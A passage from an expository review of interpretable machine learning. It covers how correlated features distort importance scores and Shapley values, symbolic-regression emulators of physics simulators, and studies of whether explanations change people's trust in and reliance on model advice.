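loss + λ × (average absolute correlation between the outputs of two curves)

Siems and colleagues tested the penalty on GAMs whose curves are small neural networks. On California housing data, it reduced the average correlation from about 0.2 to 0.05 and raised the RMSE on test data from about 0.58 to 0.64. They consider this increase in error modest, but Koike's plain linear regression had an RMSE of 0.73 on the same data. If the two experiments are comparable, the penalty removed about two fifths of the accuracy that the curves had gained over straight lines.

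The penalty made the plots easier to read. The curves for population and number of households, which had largely cancelled each other out without it, became nearly flat. The importance of most features also varied less over 60 training runs from different random starting points. But for closely related pairs, such as latitude and longitude, the importances fell into two clusters, apparently because some runs relied on one feature and some on the other. A reader who saw only one model would not know that another run could have favoured the other feature.

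Zhang and colleagues make this objection more generally. In one of their simulations, the outcome depends directly on x₁, x₅ and x₆, but x₅ is roughly the square of x₃. A GAM with the three correct features had an RMSE of 0.528, and one with x₃ in place of x₅ had an RMSE of 0.539, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. In another simulation, the penalty made the curves' outputs less correlated but left a nonlinear dependence between them, so it was still hard to tell what each feature contributed. They advise showing experts several good models instead of one. A single reproducible model may be enough for someone who only needs predictable decisions, but not for someone who wants to learn about the data.

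### Shuffling a feature creates impossible cases

A black-box model has no weights to read, but any method that scores its features must still divide credit among the same correlated inputs. Permutation importance, introduced by Breiman, shuffles a feature's values and scores the feature by how much the model's error rises. For a linear model, the rise in squared error is about twice the feature's squared weight times its variance, regardless of how correlated the features are. In the model x₁ + x₂, each feature therefore has an importance of about 2 if its variance is 1.

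Shuffling also breaks the link between features. In the example, x₁ and x₂ typically differ by about 0.14 in the real data, but by 1.41 after shuffling. Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that shuffling pregnancy status in a table that also records sex produces pregnant men. The importance score then depends on the model's predictions for cases that never occur and that it was not trained on.

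One simulation generated an outcome from ten features with known weights, where the first two features had a correlation of 0.9. Linear models ranked the features correctly. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above three other features with the same weight, and often above one whose weight was 20% larger. In a region with no data, a forest averages distant training cases, so its predictions there can depend on a feature that has no effect on the outcome.

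Linear models are not always safe, however. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression with products of pairs of features to house values in Boston, and it reached a test R² of 0.92. The importance of a zoning variable was about 220, far more than the variance of the house values, which was 84. The importance fell to 0.72 when they allowed only replacement values that were plausible given the other features. Products of features can become huge outside the range of the data. The random forest was much less affected, because its predictions never leave the range of the outcomes it was trained on.

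Restricting the shuffling solves one problem but creates another. The table shows three ways to measure feature importance in the model x₁ + x₂, each using the rise in squared error.

| Method | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle freely | 2.00 | 2.00 | 7.96 |
| Replace with values plausible given the other feature | 0.04 | 0.04 | 7.96 |
| Remove and retrain | 0.02 | 0.02 | 3.98 |

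With plausible replacements, both features look unimportant because each can make up for the other. Hooker and Mentch call this the compensation effect. An independent feature with a weight of 0.2 would have an importance of 0.08, twice that of x₁, which has a weight of 1.

Researchers disagree about whether this is an error. Borgonovo and colleagues consider the low figure correct because it measures the information that only this feature provides. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, regard it as a serious underestimate. The two sides are measuring different things. A hospital deciding whether to stop paying for a blood test needs the low figure, which shows what it would lose by dropping that test and keeping all the others. Someone who wants to know how strongly the model responds to the test result needs the weight.

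### Two kinds of Shapley value

The same disagreement surrounds Shapley values, the most popular way to divide a single prediction among its features. The idea comes from game theory, where it shares out a team's winnings among the players. For a model, one imagines learning the features of a case one at a time and noting how much each new feature changes the expected prediction. The Shapley value of feature i is its average change over all possible orders:

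φ_i = average over orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of features already known, and v(S) is the model's expected output given only those features. The values for all the features add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

Computing v(S) requires filling in the unknown features. Marginal Shapley values use cases from the whole dataset to do this, while conditional Shapley values use only cases that match the known features.

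Take a model that uses only the first feature, f = x₁, and a case with x₁ = x₂ = 1. The means are 0 and the correlation is 0.99, as before.

| Features known | Expected output, marginal | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.99 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the marginal version, learning x₁ adds 1 in either order and learning x₂ adds nothing, so the credits are 1 and 0. In the conditional version, x₁ adds 1 if it comes first and 0.01 if it comes second, an average of 0.505. x₂, which the model doesn't use, adds 0.99 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, an average of 0.495.

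Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a similar example to argue that the conditional version is wrong, because changing x₂ would not affect the output. But the marginal version relies on the same impossible cases as free shuffling. In the Boston regression, Borgonovo and colleagues found a house worth 8.8 (in thousands of dollars) for which the property tax rate had a Shapley value of 448. The calculation included versions of the house with predicted values as low as −1,000.

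Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each version has a legitimate use. Marginal values describe which inputs the model uses. Conditional values describe how much a feature reveals about the prediction, whether or not the model uses it. In one of their examples, a linear model of mortality did not include body mass index, but the index still received conditional credit because it correlates with features such as waist size. Conditional values could therefore help an auditor notice that a model indirectly depends on a characteristic its builders left out.

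Two tasks illustrate the choice. The first was to lower loan applicants' predicted risk of default. Changing features in the order of their marginal values lowered the risk much faster than following the conditional values. This result was almost guaranteed, because the test changed each feature to its average, and in a linear model the marginal value is exactly the change this produces in the prediction. The second task was to find the 40 genes, among 1,000 candidates, that determined a simulated drug response. Conditional values found more of the right genes, because the model was sparse and had kept only some genes from each correlated group. Marginal values did better with a type of linear model that spreads weight over correlated features than with the sparse one, so the choice of model can matter as much as the choice of explanation.

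Practical considerations often decide which version of Shapley values to use. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that marginal values are much easier to estimate and can show whether a model uses weight or body mass index, which helps with debugging. If a report doesn't say which version it used, readers can't tell whether a feature with a high value affects the model's output at all.

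### Remedies

Accumulated local effects avoid most impossible cases by making only small changes. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, builds the curve for a feature in four steps:

1. Divide the feature's range into short intervals, each with about the same number of cases.
2. For every case in an interval, compute the model's prediction with the feature at the upper end and at the lower end, leaving the other features alone.
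3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up these averages from left to right, and shift the curve so that its mean is zero.

Each case is compared with itself, so the effects of the other features cancel. Apley tested this with the outcome x₁ + x₂² and 200 cases close to the line x₁ = x₂. For a regression tree with 100 leaves, the accumulated curves were close to the true line and parabola. Partial dependence plots were badly wrong at low values, where they combined small values of x₁ with large values of x₂, which never occur together.

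The intervals must be short compared with the typical gap between the features, which requires a lot of data. That gap is only 0.14 when ρ is 0.99. The curves are also hard to interpret when the features interact. If the model is x₁ · x₂, the accumulated curve for x₁ is ρ(x₁² − 1), while the partial dependence plot is flat. Apley regards neither as clearly right and advises looking at both features together. Accumulated curves also don't necessarily give a better overall picture of a black box. In Selbæk and Hammer's experiments, they had about the same fidelity as partial dependence plots.

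Zhu and Apley turn the method into an importance score based on how much the accumulated effects vary. For a linear model with features of unit variance, the score equals the squared weight, whatever the correlation. It therefore avoids the impossible cases and the compensation effect. But it describes only one fitted model. For the model x₁ + x₂, it would give both features a score of 1, and for 2·x₁ it would give x₁ a score of 4 and x₂ a score of 0. These scores don't show that the two models are almost equally accurate.

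Grouping deals with this by giving correlated features joint credit. In the earlier table, removing either feature and retraining raises the error by 0.02, while removing both raises it by 3.98. The large difference shows that the features matter and are interchangeable. Hooker and Mentch say the most reliable check they know is to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and then retrain. This takes a lot of computation when there are many pairs, and it can miss a feature that several others replace only in combination. In practice, someone usually has to use knowledge of the subject to choose the groups, for example by putting all the measures of body size together.

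A more ambitious remedy is to report how much a feature matters across all good models. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), Fisher, Rudin and Dominici introduced model class reliance, the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature within the Rashomon set, the models whose error is close to the best. In the worked example, if any linear model with an error of at most 1.05 counts as good, the weight on x₁ can be anything from −0.59 to 2.59, so even its sign is uncertain. If the features were uncorrelated, the range would be 0.78 to 1.22. With correlation, the sum of the two weights still lies between 1.78 and 2.22, so it is as well determined as a single weight would be without correlation.

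These ranges depend on the class of models, the sample, and the margin, which somebody has to choose. Donnelly and colleagues found in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) that resampling the data considerably changes both the set of good models and the range of importance. They propose combining the results from many resampled datasets into one distribution, from which a reader can take an average or the middle half of the values. This requires a way to list or explore all the good models, which is practical for small trees but not for large networks. Even a wide range reflects what the data can support more accurately than a ranking does.

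### What a readable weight or curve licenses

A weight in a linear model, or a curve in a GAM without pair terms, shows exactly how the model's score changes when one input changes and the rest stay fixed, even if the inputs are correlated. This is enough to explain to loan applicants how a bank's model scored them, or to find a pattern that a doctor would want to remove. But the change may be impossible in practice, since nobody can raise their body mass index while their height and weight stay the same.

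Claims about the data need more support than one model's weights. A large weight shows that one good model relies on a feature, and a weight of zero shows that one good model can do without it, but the same may not hold for other good models. Before concluding that a feature matters, a reader needs evidence such as a narrow range of weights across the good models, or a large loss of accuracy when the modeller removes the whole group of related features and retrains.

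Claims about causes need information that the model doesn't contain. Janzing and colleagues describe an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output, but they stress that this applies only to the algorithm, not the world outside it. Zhu and Apley recall that citrus fruit protected sailors from scurvy, but boiled citrus juice did not. A model trained on fruit consumption alone would have given citrus a large and stable weight, because its data didn't include the real cause, vitamin C, which boiling destroys. Likewise, every accurate model of the pneumonia records would have treated asthma as protective. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) shows how to include indirect effects, such as one feature acting through another, but the user has to supply at least a partial order of causes and effects.

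Collecting more data of the same kind improves the estimates only slowly. When two features have a correlation of 0.99, a modeller needs about 50 times as many cases to estimate a weight as precisely as with uncorrelated features. More cases also won't help the modeller identify a cause that nobody recorded. Varying the features independently is far more effective, and researchers can often do this when the data come from a scientific simulator whose inputs they choose.

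## What do scientific simulators show about the trade-off?

A scientific simulator is a program that computes how a system behaves from equations or rules that scientists have written. Many simulators are slow. *Symbolic Regression Diagnostics of 1D Lyman-α Forest Emulator* (Behmer, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports that one high-resolution run of PRIYA, a set of simulations of the gas between galaxies, takes about 90,000 hours on one node of a supercomputer. Researchers who need thousands of runs therefore train an emulator, a fast model that approximates the simulator's outputs. An emulator can be a neural network or a short formula, so physicists can compare a black box with an interpretable model on the same task.

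Engineers often call emulators "surrogate models". *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes emulators from surrogates that explain a black box, because an emulator may not be interpretable itself. An emulator's accuracy is measured against the simulator's output rather than the real outcome.

### Why simulators make a clean test

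A deterministic simulator always gives the same output for the same inputs, so noise can't hide a simple model's errors as it can in hospital or loan records. Researchers can also run the simulator on more inputs, within their computing budget, so a complex model need not perform poorly for lack of data.

Scientists also choose the inputs to a simulator. In *Symbolic Emulators for Cosmology*, Bartlett and Pandey (2025) trained one of their emulators on 200 hypothetical universes, with inputs chosen by a Latin hypercube. This design divides the range of each input into 200 slices and uses every slice once, in random combinations, so the inputs are nearly uncorrelated. Because scientists know the governing equations, they can also check whether a formula behaves correctly in extreme cases where theory gives the answer.

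Stochastic simulators lack the first of these advantages. In an agent-based model of a city, for example, simulated residents decide where to live partly by chance, so two runs with the same inputs can give different results. Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025) warn in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* that many workflows cannot separate this randomness from the emulator's own error, and may present noise as an effect of some input. Averaging repeated runs reduces the noise, but halving it takes four times as many runs.

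Climate models are hard to interpret because modellers cannot vary every input separately. A modeller can set the amount of carbon dioxide, but the temperature, humidity and cloud water inside the model develop together.

A simulator can also be wrong about nature, and even a perfect emulator of it would reproduce its errors. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) discusses simulations of hot gas around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. None passes all eleven tests against observations, and the scientists who run them can't confidently say which features cause the failures.

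### How symbolic regression finds a formula

Symbolic regression is the main way to build an interpretable emulator. Unlike ordinary regression, it searches for the form of the formula as well as its constants. PySR is a widely used program for this. Cox, Grundler and Li (2026), in *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow*, describe its search, which goes roughly like this:

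1. The user picks the building blocks, such as addition, division and squares, and sets a maximum size. Size is the number of constants, variables and operations in a formula, so 2·x + 3 has a size of five.
2. PySR generates a population of random formulas.
3. It makes new formulas from old ones. A mutation changes one piece, for example turning x + 3 into x · 3, and a crossover swaps pieces between two formulas.
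4. It simplifies the new formulas and adjusts their constants to reduce the error on the training data.
5. Formulas that are accurate for their size survive, and the cycle repeats, often hundreds of times.
6. PySR returns the most accurate formula it found at each size, leaving out any that a shorter formula matches or beats.

The resulting list is called a Pareto front. In one of Behmer and colleagues' searches, it had 18 formulas. The shortest had a size of 1 and a training loss of 31.7, and the longest had a size of 20 and a loss of 0.0024. Sizes 4 and 12 are missing because no formula of either size improved on the best shorter one. A Pareto front is a measured version of the graph that Rudin criticised DARPA for drawing without data, although it covers only one family of models and uses length as a stand-in for readability.

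To recommend one formula from the front, PySR computes a score for each step up in size:

score = −(change in log of the squared error) / (change in size)

Suppose a formula's squared error is 0.080 at size 5, 0.020 at size 7 and 0.015 at size 11. The step to size 7 scores ln(4) / 2 = 0.69, and the step to size 11 scores ln(1.33) / 4 = 0.07, so PySR would recommend the formula of size 7. A user who needs the lower error can still choose the formula of size 11.

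### Cosmology: accurate formulas of very different lengths

The linear matter power spectrum approximates how strongly matter clumps at each length scale, and the approximation works well at large scales. Cosmologists normally compute it with the program CAMB. A formula that Eisenstein and Hu worked out by hand in the 1990s is faster but less accurate. Bartlett and Pandey searched for a correction to this formula using Operon, a program that works much like PySR.

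The search took 47 hours on 128 processor cores. It produced a formula of size 167, with 74 constants and a typical error of 0.6%. The older formula's error averages 3% and grows to about 10% at the smallest scales.

Bartlett and Pandey then used this and several other formulas in a mock analysis of a galaxy survey to estimate 25 unknown quantities. The analysis took 1.2 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 3.5 hours when a neural emulator supplied the power spectrum and about 72 hours on 128 cores with the exact calculation. The estimates closely matched those from the exact calculation, apart from small differences in two quantities that such surveys barely constrain.

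Most of the speedup came from two short formulas for cosmic distances and the growth of structure, which replaced slow numerical calculations that the neural emulator doesn't cover. When Bartlett and Pandey replaced only the network with their power-spectrum formula, the analysis ran about 20% faster, though they had not optimised either version for speed. The neural emulator approximates a different version of the spectrum, so they did not compare its accuracy with the formula's. Their test shows that formulas can be accurate enough for this survey, but it doesn't show whether they are as accurate as a network.

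The growth formula is much shorter than the one for the power spectrum. Operon found its basic form in ten seconds:

growth = a · √(b₀^(2/3) + b₁) / √((b₀ − x)^(2/3) + b₁)

Here a is the size of the universe relative to today, −x is the ratio of dark energy to matter at that time, and the constants are b₀ = 0.723 and b₁ = 1.204. In the early universe x is close to zero, the two square roots cancel, and structure grows in proportion to a. As dark energy increases relative to matter, the denominator rises and growth slows. If matter makes up 30% of the universe today, x is −2.33 and the formula gives 0.78, so dark energy has reduced the growth of structure by about 22%. The formula's error is below 0.05% throughout the range of the training data.

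The formula becomes even more accurate for times earlier than any in the training data. This impressive extrapolation is not entirely due to the search. Bartlett and Pandey knew from theory how growth behaves when x is close to zero and when dark energy dominates, and they adjusted the formula to match. A neural network could also be built to match these limits, but it is easier to see whether a formula does.

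### Heavy-ion collisions: accuracy that depends on the run

Cox and colleagues trained small neural networks and PySR formulas with a maximum size of 20 to emulate a simulator of collisions between gold nuclei. The simulator's two inputs are X, which measures how readily protons and neutrons scatter off each other in nuclear matter compared with empty space, and K, which measures how strongly nuclear matter resists compression. Its outputs describe the directions in which protons fly out. The team had 120 simulated cases for each of seven beam energies used in the FOPI experiment and 90 for the HADES experiment, and trained on three quarters of the cases.

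On the FOPI data, both kinds of emulator had an average R² above 0.98. With only two inputs and a smooth response, the formulas lost almost no accuracy. More data would probably not have changed this, since training on half the cases instead of three quarters lowered the formulas' R² by only about 0.01.

On the HADES data, the networks averaged 0.97 and hardly varied, while the formulas ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 over five runs. The test set had only about 22 cases, but the networks' steady scores suggest that most of the variation in the formulas' scores came from PySR's search. A physicist who ran PySR once could therefore get a formula that was better than the network or much worse. Cox and colleagues ran it 25 times for each problem and selected a formula by its accuracy, length and consistency across runs. When several were equally good, they chose the one whose predictions were closest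 to the network's.

Formulas did worse on the inverse problem, working out X and K from the directions of the protons. The two inputs here are outputs of the simulator, so the researchers can't sample them independently, and they are strongly correlated. The formulas and the networks both recovered X well on the FOPI data. K was harder, with an average R² of 0.35 at the lowest beam energy, and the networks consistently beat the formulas. On the HADES data, the networks improved on a linear regression for K by more than 0.2 in four runs out of five, while the formulas improved on it in only one.

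Cox and colleagues suggest that two measurements may not contain enough information to determine K, but this would limit both methods, so it can't explain why the networks did better. Their other suggestion, that PySR was limited because they allowed it only arithmetic and powers, fits the evidence better, since some of the networks' predictions had ripples that such formulas cannot easily reproduce. The team also had to discard some of the more accurate formulas for X because they divided by a quantity that reaches zero within the range of the data, which makes the prediction infinite at that point.

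The trained formulas made a million predictions in 6 to 13 seconds, compared with five to seven minutes for the networks. Each call to a tiny network took about 0.3 milliseconds or more, and much of that was probably software overhead rather than arithmetic. Most networks trained in a fraction of a second, while PySR took between one minute and half an hour.

### The Lyman-alpha forest: right values, wrong slopes

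Hydrogen between the galaxies absorbs some of the light from distant quasars, leaving a pattern of dark lines, called the Lyman-alpha forest, that shows how matter clumps on small scales. PRIYA simulates the forest at two resolutions, with 60 runs at the lower resolution, which takes less computing, and only three at the higher. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that interpolates between known points, combines the runs into an emulator with eleven adjustable parameters.

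In November 2026 Behmer and colleagues used PySR to approximate this emulator with formulas, partly to find out what it had learned. They fitted the formulas to the emulator rather than the simulator, so the errors measure fidelity to the emulator. They varied one parameter at a time and kept the others at standard values, so each formula describes one parameter's effect. The maximum formula size was 20. At the higher resolution, the average errors of the eleven formulas ranged from 0.11% to 5.16%.

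A formula with a small error could still describe the parameter's effect incorrectly. If a parameter barely changes the output, a formula that ignores it can still predict almost perfectly. With short searches, six of the eleven formulas left out the parameter they were supposed to describe. Such errors matter because cosmologists use the slope, meaning how fast the output changes with the parameter, to forecast how precisely a survey can measure the parameter. For a single parameter, a slope that is 25% too shallow makes the forecast error bar a third too wide.

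Behmer and colleagues therefore also measured the error in the slope:

slope error = median of | slope of formula / slope of emulator − 1 |

They accepted a formula if this was at most 0.25. Under ordinary training, only five of the eleven passed. They then had the search minimise the squared difference in value plus five times the squared difference in slope, and nine passed. The table shows five of the parameters. Some of the formulas used to measure the slopes are slightly shorter than those used for the average error.

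| Parameter | Average error | Slope error, ordinary training | Slope error, training on slopes too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average absorption | 0.24% | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Tilt of the early density fluctuations | 5.16% | 0.365 | 0.160 |
| Matter density | 1.16% | 0.697 | 0.063 |
| Hubble parameter | 1.68% | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| Heating by black holes | 0.38% | 1.418 | 0.771 |

The last row has one of the smallest average errors and one of the worst slopes. *Surrogate Fidelity* warns that two models can agree on their predictions but not on what drives them, and this row is an example. The repair is also less dependable than the result of nine out of eleven suggests. At two other cosmic epochs, eight and six formulas passed, and only five parameters passed at all three epochs.

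The team also added the separate effects together to predict what happens when several parameters change at once. This sum leaves out interactions between the parameters, as a GAM without pair terms does. Average errors were mostly below 1%, but the worst error reached 9.8% for three parameters that describe how quasars stripped electrons from helium. These three parameters act through the same physical process.

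A single formula for six parameters was much harder to find. A formula of size 25 could reproduce the emulator's values, but only by giving several parameters nearly the same effect or dropping one. A formula of size 100 recovered about five of the six independent effects, but few people would find a formula that long easy to read. Each search took between 2.4 and 4.9 hours.

### Cloud cover: a larger gap and better transfer

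A climate model typically divides the atmosphere into cells 50 to 100 km wide, much larger than most clouds, so it needs a rule to estimate what share of a cell is cloudy from the cell's average conditions. In *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023) learned such rules from the output of a global simulation with a grid of about 2.5 km, averaged over cells of about 80 km.

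The researchers had 24 candidate inputs, but PySR uses only five or six no matter how many it receives, so they gave it the five that had been most useful to neural networks: humidity, cloud ice, cloud water, temperature and the change in humidity with height. They searched about 600 formulas for ones that were accurate, readable and physically sensible. For instance, more humidity should never mean less cloud. The formula they preferred has 11 adjustable constants.

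| Model | Squared error | Typical error, in percentage points of cloud cover |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear model | 250.4 | 15.8 |
| PySR formula, 5 inputs | 104.0 | 10.2 |
| Neural network, 10 inputs | 34.6 | 5.9 |
| Neural network, 24 inputs | 30.5 | 5.5 |

The formula has an R² of 0.94, which Grundner and colleagues call comparable to the performance of neural networks. But the largest network has less than a third of the formula's squared error, and its R² works out to about 0.98. Its additional inputs explain some of the gap, though a network with the same five inputs as the formula also did better, with an R² above 0.95. The researchers had hundreds of millions of samples, so a shortage of data did not limit the networks. Of the four cases, this one shows the clearest loss of accuracy.

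The ranking changed when the team tested the models on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that draws on observations and in which cloud ice reaches twice the highest values in the simulation. After each model was adjusted to a few of the new samples, the formula transferred better than the other leading models, including the networks. The formula can be retuned from very few samples because it has only 11 constants, whereas a network has thousands of weights to adjust. For a climate model that has to work under conditions nobody has yet observed, better transfer may matter more than the formula's larger error on the original simulation.

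Correlated inputs made the models harder to interpret, as they often do. In the fine simulation, the researchers had defined a small cell as cloudy whenever its cloud water and ice exceeded a threshold. Yet relative humidity was the most informative input for the large cells in every type of model they tried. The weight on the change in humidity with height was positive in some models and negative in others. A reader could not have recovered the researchers' rule from the inputs the models relied on most.

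### Where formulas struggle

The most obvious difficulty is handling many inputs. The number of possible formulas grows quickly with each added input, and most of the successes above involve between one and five. In their *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences* (2025), Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues advise that deep networks may be a better choice if a problem has many interrelated inputs or if only accuracy matters. They advocate symbolic regression, which makes this concession more credible.

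Sharp transitions are hard to capture in a short formula because smooth functions need many terms to approximate a sudden change. Grundner and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a rule by hand that sets cloud cover to zero in any cell without cloud water or ice. Averaging the fine simulation over large cells had already smoothed out its threshold. In the power-spectrum formula, two long expressions mainly turn a set of ripples on and off at the right scales.

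None of these emulators predicts a chaotic path in detail. The cosmological formulas predict how matter clumps on average, not where each galaxy ends up. The cloud formula estimates cloud cover from conditions at the same moment and does not forecast the weather. Averages like these can be smooth even when the underlying motion is chaotic, so the good results do not extend to predicting the motion itself. Palar and colleagues list explaining emulators of systems that change over time as an open problem.

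Bartlett and colleagues expect a formula to extrapolate well if it has captured something close to the true relationship, but warn that it can otherwise fail dramatically outside the training data. Behmer and colleagues found problems even inside the training range. When they let an input appear as an exponent, some formulas fitted well overall but went wrong near the edges. They also excluded sines and cosines, because these produced slopes that oscillated where the emulator's were smooth. Cox and colleagues suspected that they needed sines and cosines, so the choice of which functions to allow depends on the problem.

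### Is a short formula an understood one?

In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) call a model interpretable if people can follow its structure, and explainable if they can connect that structure to what they know about the subject. Some formulas that astronomers have used for years, such as those for the density of dark matter around galaxies, are interpretable but not explained. Astronomers can see how the constants in such a formula change its curve, but nobody can derive the curve's shape from basic physics.

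The growth formula meets both standards, since theory can account for the role of each part. The power-spectrum formula is harder to judge. Bartlett and Pandey say that its terms cannot in general be understood by looking at them. By plotting the terms separately, they identified one that corrects the older formula at small scales and another that produces the ripples left by sound waves in the early universe. A reader has to study the plots to understand the formula, much as with a GAM. Another search could also produce a different formula from the same data.

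The table illustrates the problem with four short heavy-ion formulas that Cox and colleagues selected for the same output, the slope of the protons' sideways flow. The last two columns give the change each formula predicts when K rises from 200 to 300.

| Beam energy (MeV per nucleon) | Formula | R² | Change if X = 1 | Change if X = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | X(−0.204X + 0.000386K + 0.742) − 0.169 | 0.993 | 0.039 | 0.019 |
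| 600 | X(0.757 − 0.163X) − 25.937/K | 0.997 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | (1.038 − 7.047/K − 0.0854/X)⁸ | 0.999 | 0.054 | 0.027 |
| 1,200 | (X − 0.135)(−0.221X + 0.972 − 40.286/K) | 0.998 | 0.058 | 0.025 |

The physics should change gradually with beam energy, but the formulas look unrelated. For example, an eighth power appears at 1,000 and is gone by 1,200, and it is hard to imagine a physical reason for that. The formulas nevertheless describe similar behaviour when X is 1, where the predicted effects of K rise smoothly from 0.039 to 0.058. When X is 0.5, the formula for 600 predicts an effect about twice as large as its neighbours do. That formula has no interaction between X and K, so someone who read only it might conclude that X and K act independently, but the missing interaction is probably an accident of the search.

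Saves and colleagues warn that the Rashomon effect creates this danger for emulators in general. Formulas make the differences easier to notice, but only if somebody compares several good ones.

### What physicists expect, and who does the work

Physicists, like statisticians, disagree about the trade-off. In a 2018 discussion of neural networks at the Large Hadron Collider, Guest, Cranmer and Whiteson wrote that "generically we should anticipate a trade-off between performance and interpretability" (quoted by Doboszewski and Elder). Gambhir and colleagues instead describe a trade-off between interpretability and expressivity, the range of functions that a model can fit. They place model families on a chart of these two properties, but admit that the ranking is subjective.

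A model that can fit more functions is more accurate only if the problem needs those functions, and Gambhir and colleagues recommend the most interpretable model that is just expressive enough. The heavy-ion emulators for the FOPI data needed very little expressivity, but modeling cloud cover needed more than 11 constants could supply. Gambhir and colleagues also think emulators are among the models that least need to be interpretable, because scientists already understand the simulator and can check the emulator against it.

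Bartlett and Pandey, however, write that formulas can be as accurate as numerical emulators and much faster. Doboszewski and Elder cite 2022 work by Dold and Fahrion as another case without a trade-off. Dold and Fahrion found that their machine learning models could produce astronomical catalogues similar in quality to existing ones. But the existing catalogues came from statistical modelling and from fitting the shapes of objects, so the comparison does not show how an interpretable model would do against the best black box.

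Doboszewski and Elder describe a different trade-off, between interpretability and experts' time. Following Rudin, they accept that an interpretable model can often match a black box, but only if experts build a good deal of subject knowledge into it. All four emulator projects support this. Bartlett and Pandey inspected every formula on their fronts by hand and corrected the ones they chose to obey known limits. Grundner and colleagues wrote down seven physical constraints and searched hundreds of formulas for one that met most of them. Cox and colleagues needed 25 runs and a set of selection rules, and Behmer and colleagues had to rewrite the training objective.

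Behmer and colleagues' 254 searches took 177 core-hours in total, which is negligible next to a single high-resolution PRIYA run. In black hole imaging, people's time is scarcer than computing time, because telescopes already collect data faster than the teams can analyse them. The first image of the black hole in the galaxy M87, published in 2019, used observations from 2017, but the image from the 2018 observations did not appear until 2024. The telescope network now observes for about a week a year, and planned extensions would raise this to three months and later to the whole year.

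Doboszewski and Elder conclude that astronomers may use opaque methods to make these images, provided that independent methods check the results. The teams already trust only features that appear with every method, such as the bright ring, and disregard those that vary, such as the positions of bright spots on it. The argument is reasonable for images, but the checks take expert time and work only if the methods don't share a fault. A network trained on simulations of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy would inherit any errors in them, and so would every other method trained on the same simulations.

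## Does transparency make people trust a model, and does it help them use it well?

A doctor or loan officer usually has to decide whether to follow a model's advice on a single case, without a second model to check it against. If the model is transparent, they can see how it works, which might lead them to trust it more or to notice its mistakes more often. These two effects can conflict, because a person who finds a mistake has a reason to trust the model less.

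Researchers measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Trust is an attitude, which they usually measure by asking people for a rating. Reliance is what people do with the model's advice. Decision quality is how often the final decision is right. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) treats over-reliance as a possible result of too much trust, but notes that it can also come from error or from a wish to avoid responsibility.

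Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, measure both on cases where the person's first answer differs from the model's:

over-reliance = wrong advice followed / all wrong advice

under-reliance = correct advice rejected / all correct advice

Suppose someone disagrees with a model on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the model is right on 60 of them. If the person follows the advice half the time, whether or not it is correct, 50 of the final answers are right. If an explanation makes the model more persuasive and the person follows 80% of all advice, 56 are right. But if the model is right on only 40 of the questions, the same change lowers the number of right answers from 50 to 44. A large gain requires the person to tell good advice from bad. Someone who follows 80% of the correct advice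 and 20% of the wrong advice gets 80 answers right, whether the model is right on 60 questions or 40.

Trust and reliance go together. Srinivasan and Thomason asked 20 doctors to diagnose 30 patients each from written symptoms, with advice from a simulated assistant that was right about 71% of the time. After every case, the doctors learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The researchers didn't assign trust levels at random, so some of this may reflect differences between doctors. Less confident doctors may both trust the assistant more and change their answers more often.

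### Pooled results

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% interval 0.174 to 0.218), so differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust. They call the relationship moderate in some parts of the paper and weak in others, but it is weak by the scale they cite. Results also varied across the studies by much more than chance would explain. A third of the studies measured trust with interviews, observation and other qualitative methods, which are hard to turn into a correlation.

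Who built a tool can matter more to people's trust than an explanation of how it works. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped design a tool that showed their carbon footprints. Detailed breakdowns of the calculation had little effect on their trust. They trusted the tool mainly because researchers had built it, rather than a for-profit company.

The most useful pooled evidence on decision quality comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026). It combined 27 articles in which people chose between options, and each person's score was the share of decisions they got right. The effect size, Hedges' g, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. People who had a model's advice and an explanation did better than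 people with no help (g = 0.52), but only slightly better than people who had the advice alone (g = 0.09, 95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation of people's accuracy is 10 percentage points, adding explanations to the advice would raise accuracy by about 0.9 points.

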